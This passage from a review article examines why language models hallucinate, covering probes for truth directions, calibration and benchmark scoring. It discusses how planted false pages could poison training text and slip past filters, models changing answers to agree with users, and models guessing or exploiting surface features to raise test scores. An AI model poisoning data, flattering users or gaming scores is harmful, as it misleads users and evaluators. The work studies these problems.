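Santosh Vempala called the work of Kalai and colleagues "entirely theoretical" in a talk presenting it. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier form of the bound. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. These models choose each item based only on the one before it, so they easily combine details from different films. As the share of records that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below that share, which is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

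Miao and Kearns also made models less calibrated on purpose. They trained T5-Small on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. Hallucinations fell by about 40%, probably because the model wrote more often about facts it had learned well. In two GPT-2 models, however, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, while repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8–10%.

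Under the theorem, a model that never errs cannot be calibrated in this sense. This is a much weaker claim than that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, although most tests reward guessing.

Finished language models differ greatly in how often they abstain when they lack a fact. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify invented microbe species and could answer "NA" if they did not recognise the name. The worst, a small Llama model, classified 92% of the invented species as if they existed, while GPT-5-nano did so for 0.5%. This shows that a language model can abstain when a fact is missing,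 but a program that answered "NA" to everything would have had a perfect score on this test.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no mistakes, but real text contradicts itself. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours the truth when right and wrong answers are equally common. The training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the text and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

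As with the three-digit sums, a model that learns the correct method need not memorise each solution. It would have to memorise random errors individually, but a consistent false rule would also let it produce answers without memorising each one, so training may not favour the correct method over the false rule.

Researchers usually test for such a preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer and checking which the model gives a higher probability. Krestnikov shows that this can mislead. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, and that there are ten equally likely ways to go wrong. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. The correct solution is more probable than any single wrong one, even though the wrong ones together are just as probable.

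Krestnikov therefore compared the probability of the correct solution, $p_0$, with the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ of all the errors that the procedure for generating them could have produced:

$$\text{correct answer's share} = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_k}$$

A model that merely copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50% on this measure. The results for the main experiment were:

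| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: correct answer's share | Random errors: pairwise comparisons won | Consistent false rule: correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models favoured the correct answer by nine percentage points more than copying would. A second collection of problems gave almost the same result, 59.4%. In the pairwise test, the preference looked about four times as large, and the smaller models appeared to have it too. Very small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred in the text, even when, as Krestnikov found, they are trained only on correct solutions. Their low shares therefore do not mean that they preferred errors.

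The consistent false rules did about as well as the correct ones at every model size. The correct answer's share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7–49.3%. A different false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, did worse, with the correct answer's share at 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception, so it is unclear which false rules training filters out.

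An earlier version of the paper also claimed that the preference for truth grows with the amount of information needed to describe the false system. The main evidence was that the correct answer's win rate in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79% when two false rules replaced one. But its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, along with claims that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance and that models of every size prefer the truth.

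The results still count against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' view that nothing in the process favours true continuations, because training modestly favoured the truth over random errors. It seems to favour text that the model can predict from a pattern. In further experiments, where the errors followed a pattern that the model could learn from one digit of the problem, the correct answer's share fell to 43–45%. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the text.

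Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and the experiment provides little evidence about them. The models in the main experiment were tiny. Further runs with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave a similar contrast, but they too used only artificial mathematics and no post-training. On the web, a false rule of arithmetic would conflict with receipts, textbooks and computer code that all follow the correct one, while a falsehood that many people repeat may be contradicted much less often.

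### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) studied such popular falsehoods with 817 questions on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. It calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the model's training text makes that answer likely. When the researchers asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

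The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. Larger models were generally less truthful, although they did better on similarly worded questions that did not involve misconceptions. This fits the idea that the larger models had learned their training text better, including its mistakes. But the 58% doesn't measure everyday accuracy, because Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions after the largest GPT-3 had answered them incorrectly.

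The trend has since reversed. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report that the most capable models now often score highest. Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

TruthfulQA scores are weaker evidence than they look. Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin responded with a two-option version. But *Judging by the cover* finds that six surface features, such as length and the number of negations, still identify the true answer in two-option questions 68.9% of the time. A model could therefore improve its score partly by learning what true answers tend to look like.

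### Planted falsehoods

Someone can also write false pages in the hope that they will end up in a model's training text. (Planting pages for a model to find in a web search is a separate problem.) Planted pages can all contain the same false claim, which makes them more like Krestnikov's consistent errors than ordinary mistakes.

Krestnikov ran a similar experiment with Wikipedia paragraphs, making the same substitutions throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 45.9–48.7% of new pairs. The pairwise test is fairer here than with random errors because each paragraph has only one false version, but the two versions usually differed in length.

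The proportion of false solutions also mattered in the mathematics experiments. When solutions following a false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90%. By this reasoning, falsehoods are easiest to plant about obscure subjects. If three honest pages mention a small company's founder, seven planted pages would make up 70% of the text on that question. Seven pages giving a false capital for Australia would make up a tiny share, because a vast number of atlases, news reports and government documents give the correct one.

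However, Krestnikov cites research by Souly and colleagues (2025) on "near-constant poison counts" in language models, which suggests that the number of planted documents can matter more than their share of the text. Developers can try to filter such documents out before training, but Krestnikov warns that coordinated errors would escape filters that look for diversity among the errors.

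## Whether models carry an internal signal of truth

A model learns from text that mixes truths with misprints, myths and deliberate falsehoods, but it might still process true statements differently from false ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who describe text generation as a random walk, think nothing inside the model separates a true continuation from a false one. Researchers can test this by recording a model's internal activity while it processes statements they know to be true or false.

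### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is true, from a hidden state.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual recipe. For one topic, they take about 1,100 labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", run each one through the model, and record the hidden state at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. They then fit one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, so that this formula comes out close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones:

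$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (h - \mu)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $\mu$ is the average hidden state of the training statements, and $w$ is the list of weights. The probe subtracts the average from the hidden state, multiplies each resulting number by its weight and adds up the products. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The probe does not change the model. In the space of hidden states, the weights define an arrow that researchers call a "truth direction".

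Most studies score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A score near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but ranks false statements above true ones.

A probe's high score on statements like those in its training set is little proof that it detects truth. With 4,096 weights and 1,100 examples, it can fit any accidental difference between the true and false statements. Researchers therefore test for transfer by training a probe on one topic, such as the locations of cities, and applying it unchanged to another, such as Spanish vocabulary. Accidental differences seldom carry over, so a probe that still works probably responds to something that true statements on both topics have in common.

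### Early results

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) showed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that researchers can find such a direction without labels. Their method relies on the fact that either a statement or its negation must be true, but not both. If the probe gives a statement the probability $p^+$ and its negation $p^-$, the method minimises

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

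The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term rules out the useless solution of setting both to 0.5.

Truth meets these conditions, but so do other properties. If most people believe a statement, most people disbelieve its negation, so a probe for popular belief would also meet them. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised this kind of objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They also tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained with labels in 2023, and Poulis and colleagues report that these probes failed on negated versions of the statements.

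A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect how likely the text is, because true sentences are often likelier than false ones. To test this, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained a comparison probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. This probe separated true from false statements about cities better than chance, but generally did poorly on other topics. They also included statements in which the likelier ending is the false one. For example, "The city of Paris is not in" is more likely to end with "France" than with "Japan", though only "Japan" makes the sentence true. Some probes trained on true and false statements classified such sentences correctly, which the likelihood of the text could not explain.

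In *Truth Is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for why probes have trouble with negation. They found two directions, one that separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", and another that reverses when "not" appears. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two. Vicidomini (2026) found the same pattern in a small Qwen model in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954 on negated statements.

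A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 sorted negated statements almost perfectly backwards, while the same kind of probe in the middle layers sorted them correctly. The early layers may encode the association between words such as "Paris" and "France", with only later layers accounting for the "not".

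### How much wording alone predicts

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that uses only short sequences of words and characters from each statement, and nothing from the model. If the classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence of what the model has computed. The published probes were for Llama-2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. The figures below are accuracies, and guessing would score 0.50.

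| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probe, 13 billion | Probe, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City locations, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City locations | Negated city locations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

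Within a single topic, wording barely predicted truth for most statements, but it did so with 97–99% accuracy for number comparisons. A sentence that begins "Ninety-one is larger than" is nearly always true, so a classifier can learn to look for a big number at the start. When the test sentences say "smaller than" instead, the same rule gets everything wrong, which explains the 0.00. The smaller model's probe did hardly better, at 0.07, so it had probably picked up a similar clue.

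Both successful transfers used probes trained on a relation together with its opposite, which makes such clues useless. Number words don't help with Spanish vocabulary either, yet the probe classified 97% of the translations correctly. The hidden states therefore contain something that separates true statements from false ones on at least these unrelated topics. This refutes the claim that nothing inside a model distinguishes them, but it doesn't show what the difference consists of.

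### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer more widely, using five kinds of statement: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgements. Each kind had about 1,200 examples, half of them false, except ethics, which had 4,000. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four.

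The same probes failed when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding an invented biography of the user ("I have a PhD in Mathematics from Berkeley") and the answer this user supposedly favoured. When the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie and paired it with a case in which the model had kept its original answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at telling the two apart, barely better than guessing.

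Ying and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect lies, but the model may not be lying. It may take a mathematician's opinion as evidence, as people often do when they change their answers. If the model now treats the new answer as better supported, a truth probe has no lie to detect. However, a probe trained on the sycophantic cases themselves scored above 0.95, so the hidden states do differ in those cases.

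In another test, the prompt instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true statements counted as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe that perfectly detected literal truth would score 0 here, and one that detected obedience to the instruction would score 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, which fits neither.

A single probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the kinds of truth and lies together did about as well on each kind as a probe specialised for it. They conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, some working for every kind of statement and others for only one. But a probe with thousands of weights can also look general by adding several specialised signals together, which Ying and colleagues suggest as one reading of their general direction.

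Post-training seems to contribute to the failure on sycophancy. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on the other kinds of truth except ethics scored 0.74 on the sycophantic cases. In the chat versions, the scores fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. A detector built before post-training may therefore stop working afterwards.

### Truth that takes several steps to work out

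Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth but kept the statements simple. Poulis and colleagues held the kind of truth fixed and made statements about the same cities harder to check. Checking "The city of Paris is in France" requires one fact. Checking "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" requires five facts and a count. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82 on them. A probe trained on two-city versions, which the model can check by comparing two facts without counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements.

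Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes worked well on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", but a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The signal seems to be strong where the model can recall the answer and weak where it has to store intermediate results.

These models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether they could solve the harder problems when asked. If a model cannot work out a sum without writing out the steps, its hidden states contain no truth signal for a probe to detect. Harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the scores.

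When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts turned by almost 90 degrees. Probes trained on one-operation sums also transferred better to simple facts, with their score rising from 0.96 to perfect. Models may not evaluate a statement they merely read in the same way as one they are asked to judge.

### Truth or agreement with the training text

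The sentence "Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor" is literally false, because neither Frodo nor Mordor exists. A signal that treats it like a sentence about the boiling point of water responds to what a body of text supports, not to the state of the world. This result is not a defect in the model, since people also call the sentence true, meaning true in the story. But it shows that the probe's reading can come from books alone.

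In these studies, the true statements are mostly the ones that agree with the training text, because researchers choose facts that are easy to look up. When most pages repeat the same mistake, a probe trained on statements about capitals and translations would probably mark that mistake as true. The probe's output is therefore sensitive to the truth, in Nozick's sense, only to the extent that the training text was.

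Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point to a related problem with the labels. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have learned where Bissau is. In that case, a probe trained to classify the statement as false learns the researchers' labels instead of something about the model. An ordinary probe also has to classify every statement as true or false, even "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which names two invented places.

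Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe with a third category, "neither", and a way to express uncertainty. It searches the whole sentence for the relevant token instead of always reading the full stop. Across 16 open models, they found a separate signal for "neither", and found that truth and falsehood are not represented as exact opposites. Common probing methods did not find a reliable direction that transferred, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model.

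The signal also weakens where the model has learned less. Vicidomini's small Qwen model scored 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, but 0.792 on 250 pairs from a collection with many obscure ones. Prompted with 200 facts from that collection, the model completed only 32% correctly.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether its answer is true. False answers that draw on real associations look much like true answers inside the model, and standard detectors miss them. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia would be an error of this kind. False answers without such associations, which might include an invented birthday for an unknown person, form a distinct group that is easier to detect.

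### The model's own preferred answer

A probe might also be detecting which answer the model gives a higher probability. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* by training probes on pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, with the right one always labelled as correct. Like Nakkiran and colleagues, they count all the wordings of an answer together. In one version, the model gave the right answers a much higher probability than the wrong ones, and in the other it gave the wrong answers a higher probability.

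The two kinds of training gave opposite results on the same new questions. In all twelve comparisons, probes from the first chose the right answer more often than a baseline based on the model's average log-probability for each answer, and probes from the second chose it less often. A probe that had found a separate signal for correctness should have done well after either kind of training. Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs in which both answers were wrong, using only the model's preference between them as the label. Although these pairs contained no right answers, the resulting probes chose the right answer more often than the baseline on two of the test sets.

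This does not contradict Marks and Tegmark, because the probability a model gives a sentence differs from the probability that it will label the sentence true. A model may give "The city of Paris is not in Japan" a low probability, since few people write it, and still almost always answer "true" when asked whether it is. A probe that detects which answer the model would give would pass their test of likelihood, but it would be wrong exactly when the model's answer is wrong.

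Quattrociocchi and colleagues are wrong that nothing inside a model separates true from false, but a narrower version of their point is right. The evidence from probes is consistent with an internal signal of what the model has learned to treat as true. That signal is useful where the training text is reliable, but it provides no independent check where the text contains errors.

### Whether hidden states hold more than the answer

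Some researchers have hoped that a model's hidden states contain correct answers that its output leaves out. In October 2026, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues reported in *Correctness Is a Direction* that using hidden states to choose answers produced large gains in accuracy. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the one for the right answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction for scoring new answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of school science questions from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, the five models' accuracy rose from 29–40% to 72–81%.

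In a revised version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, Armstrong and colleagues compare the direction with the model's choice among lettered options. The direction does worse on every test except TruthfulQA.

The baseline probably explains most of the reversal. The earlier version scored each option separately and took the one with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's answer. With lettered options, the prompt lists all of them and the model picks a letter. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) had already shown that presenting the options together changed scores on the same science questions by up to 35% and raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on another test from 48% to 89%. The earlier gains therefore came largely from comparing the hidden states with a baseline that understated how well the models could answer.

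The test itself may partly explain the TruthfulQA exception, because surface features give away many of its true answers, and 50 examples may be enough to learn a direction that tracks those features. In the earlier version, a direction learned from the science questions improved TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 percentage points. The method also didn't help when a model wrote its own answers. Choosing among five answers by score gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five.

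In other comparisons, too, most of the information a probe provides is available without it. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence visible in the output removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector that already used information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task about whether certain identifiers exist, the gain was less than 0.01, but the detector was already close to perfect on that task.

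If a model had private information about its own mistakes, its hidden states should predict them better than another model's do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes on both sets of hidden states to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. The two did about equally well on standard tests. One possible reason is that models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so a probe can succeed by recognising hard questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over simple features of the prompt. It argues that this is to be expected because correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

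*Revealing economic facts* (2025) offers evidence on the other side. It estimated economic statistics from language models' hidden states, using a linear model fitted to a few dozen known values. These estimates were often more accurate than the figures the language models wrote, especially for less common statistics, and this held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Numbers may be a special case, because a model can represent whether a region is rich or poor without being able to produce an exact figure. The known values also give the linear model a likely range, which a language model does not have when the prompt contains only the question.

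### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe shows that information is present, but not whether it influences the answer. It may even detect an answer that the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning. Sixteen tokens before the final answer first appeared in the conclusion, a probe could predict it no better than chance. One token before, the probe's score was 0.857. Someone who tested only the later position might conclude that the model had settled on an answer, when the probe may have been detecting the next word.

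Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's answers by adding it to the hidden states, a method called steering. Ying and colleagues tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Steering had almost no effect where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer.

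Yu and colleagues found that the effect could reverse. They built a steering direction to favour correct answers and applied it to a Gemma model. The direction favoured whichever answer the model already gave the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong.

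## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

An internal signal of what a model has learned to treat as true does not protect readers from errors in its training text. But if the model showed how likely each answer was to be wrong, readers could check the doubtful answers and rely on the others. This requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy.

### How to measure calibration

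Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives a confidence with each answer. To test its calibration, researchers group the answers by confidence and count how many in each group are right:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 points |

This invented model is overconfident except when its stated confidence is 50%. A common summary measure, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8 percentage points.

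A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The model got 680 answers (68%) right, so if it had said 68% every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but readers could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. AUROC, also used for probes, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.65 for the answers in the table, counting ties as half, and 0.5 for a model that always says 68%, the same as guessing.

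### Probability, stated confidence and tone

"Confidence" can refer to the probability a model assigns to an answer, the figure it states when asked how sure it is, or the certainty its prose conveys. These can differ. A model might assign "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, state a confidence of 95%, and write "The capital of Australia is Canberra" without hedging. Most chatbot users see only the prose, and their confidence in the answer may differ from the certainty it conveys.

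Researchers can also show a model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true. They then compare the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next token. This measure, called P(True), uses token probabilities to estimate the model's confidence that the answer is correct, rather than how likely its wording is.

A model's stated confidence may not refer to its answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models questions and, in a separate message after each response, asked for their confidence from 0 to 100. Models were supposed to reply 0 if they had not answered, but they did so after 7% to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. Claude 5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Haiku mostly gave high figures after abstaining, such as 95 or 98, which probably expressed confidence in the decision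 to abstain.

### Before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on questions with four options. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards whole answers, weakened the match.

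A likely cause of poorly calibrated token probabilities is the reward for single answers, which, as Wagner and Abend pointed out, favours putting all the probability on the best answer. At a temperature near zero, this need not change which option the model picks or how accurate it is, but the model's probability no longer shows how often it is wrong. The model may still be able to state a sensible figure when asked, so poorly calibrated token probabilities don't prove that its stated confidence is poorly calibrated.

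### Stated confidence in recent models

Şenol and colleagues tested stated confidence in August 2026 on 3,000 questions near or beyond the limits of what models know. They counted only answers that a model gave without hedging. The calibration errors ranged from 14 percentage points for Claude 5 Sonnet to 74 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Newer models did better than older ones from the same family:

| Older and newer model | Calibration error, in points | Share of questions on which the model abstained or hedged |
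|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 5 Sonnet | 40, then 14 | 82%, then 74% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 4.5 Haiku | 52, then 42 | 86%, then 86% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4-mini | 70, then 37 | 28%, then 28% |
| Llama 3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick | 46, then 39 | 36%, then 43% |

Calibration and caution seem to be separate skills. GPT-5.4-mini stated much more realistic confidence than GPT-4o mini but attempted just as many questions.

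These errors are far larger than everyday use would produce, because half of the questions had no right answer that the model could know. A quarter were about invented people, places and ideas, and another quarter were about a document from which the researchers had removed the answer. Every unhedged answer to these questions is wrong, so the calibration error on them is the model's average stated confidence. The other half were about obscure facts and events after the model's training. The researchers excluded any response that used written-out reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

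### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues' theorem about missing facts covers only pretraining. The second half of their paper explains why models keep guessing after post-training. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with any chance of being right should write something, and a specific guess such as "September 30" can earn a point that "some time in autumn" cannot. Guessing also gives a model the best expected score on any test graded this way, however well its confidence matches its accuracy.

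Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. On the other 300, the first abstains, while the second guesses and gets 60 right. The second scores 76% and the first 70%, although the second gave 240 wrong answers and the first gave none. A developer that chooses between versions of a model by such scores will keep the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

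Their alternative is to state a confidence threshold, $t$, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model with a probability $p$ of being right, the average score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is zero when $p$ equals $t$, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above the threshold. At $t = 0.75$, an error loses three points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer given with 60% confidence scores 0.6 points on average under ordinary grading. With the penalty, it scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. The cautious model in the earlier example would still score 700, while the one that guesses would fall from 760 to 40.

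Some exams work this way, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues call a model "behaviourally calibrated" if it answers only when it is at least $t$ confident. Researchers can vary $t$ and check whether the model's errors fall as the threshold rises. The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number, which avoids awkward sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

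Kalai and colleagues want to add such thresholds to the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. They argue that separate hallucination tests have little influence while better-known tests continue to reward guessing. The case for a penalty is weaker in programming. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced a new test of factual knowledge, argues that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail can be useful when writing code. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, while a reader often has no quick way to check a fact such as a date.

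The argument shows that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. It does not measure how much of models' guessing this grading causes, and developers can use other rewards in training.

### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that penalises errors. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have to answer from memory, without a web search. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

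The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. It runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right one raises it, which is Kalai and colleagues' penalty at $t = 0.5$. A program that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

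The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easily mistaken for the share of a model's answers that are false. It is actually the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct one:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50%, it gives wrong answers to half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all questions. Its index is 60 − 20 = 40.

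In November 2025, the highest index was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, has Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead with 67. The table fills in some figures by arithmetic from the published ones:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
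| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum reasoning (2026) | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |

The scores from the two years are not strictly comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the comparison probably understates the progress. Artificial Analysis has published 600 of the original questions, and developers could have trained their models on them. This does not seem to have distorted the results, since the average difference between 86 models' scores on public and private questions was 0.2 points.

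Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, although it gives far fewer wrong answers. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a very accurate model can have a high rate if it guesses on the few questions it doesn't know. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly, answers 4% incorrectly and doesn't attempt 1% would have a rate of 80%. By contrast, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate in 2025 but gave more wrong answers than right ones.

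The share of attempted answers that are right is more useful to someone reading an answer. Leaving out partly correct answers, this share was about 54% for Claude 4.1 Opus and is about 87% for Fable. Fable, the current leader, is therefore wrong in roughly one of every eight answers it gives on this test. The questions are much harder than most everyday ones, and the models could not look anything up.

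Which model is best depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 now have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Neither has one of the top three index scores, so they can't have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Suppose one of them answered 60% correctly. It would have been wrong on 1.6%, and its index would be 58, below Fable's 67. But if each error subtracted nine points, the penalty for a 90% threshold, the Gemini model would score about 46 and Fable about −29.

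Fable might abstain more often if the prompt stated the larger penalty, but the instruction to answer only when "confident" sets no threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue for explicit thresholds because, without one, every model has to trade accuracy against errors, and no model is best for every purpose unless it is always right.

### Training models to abstain

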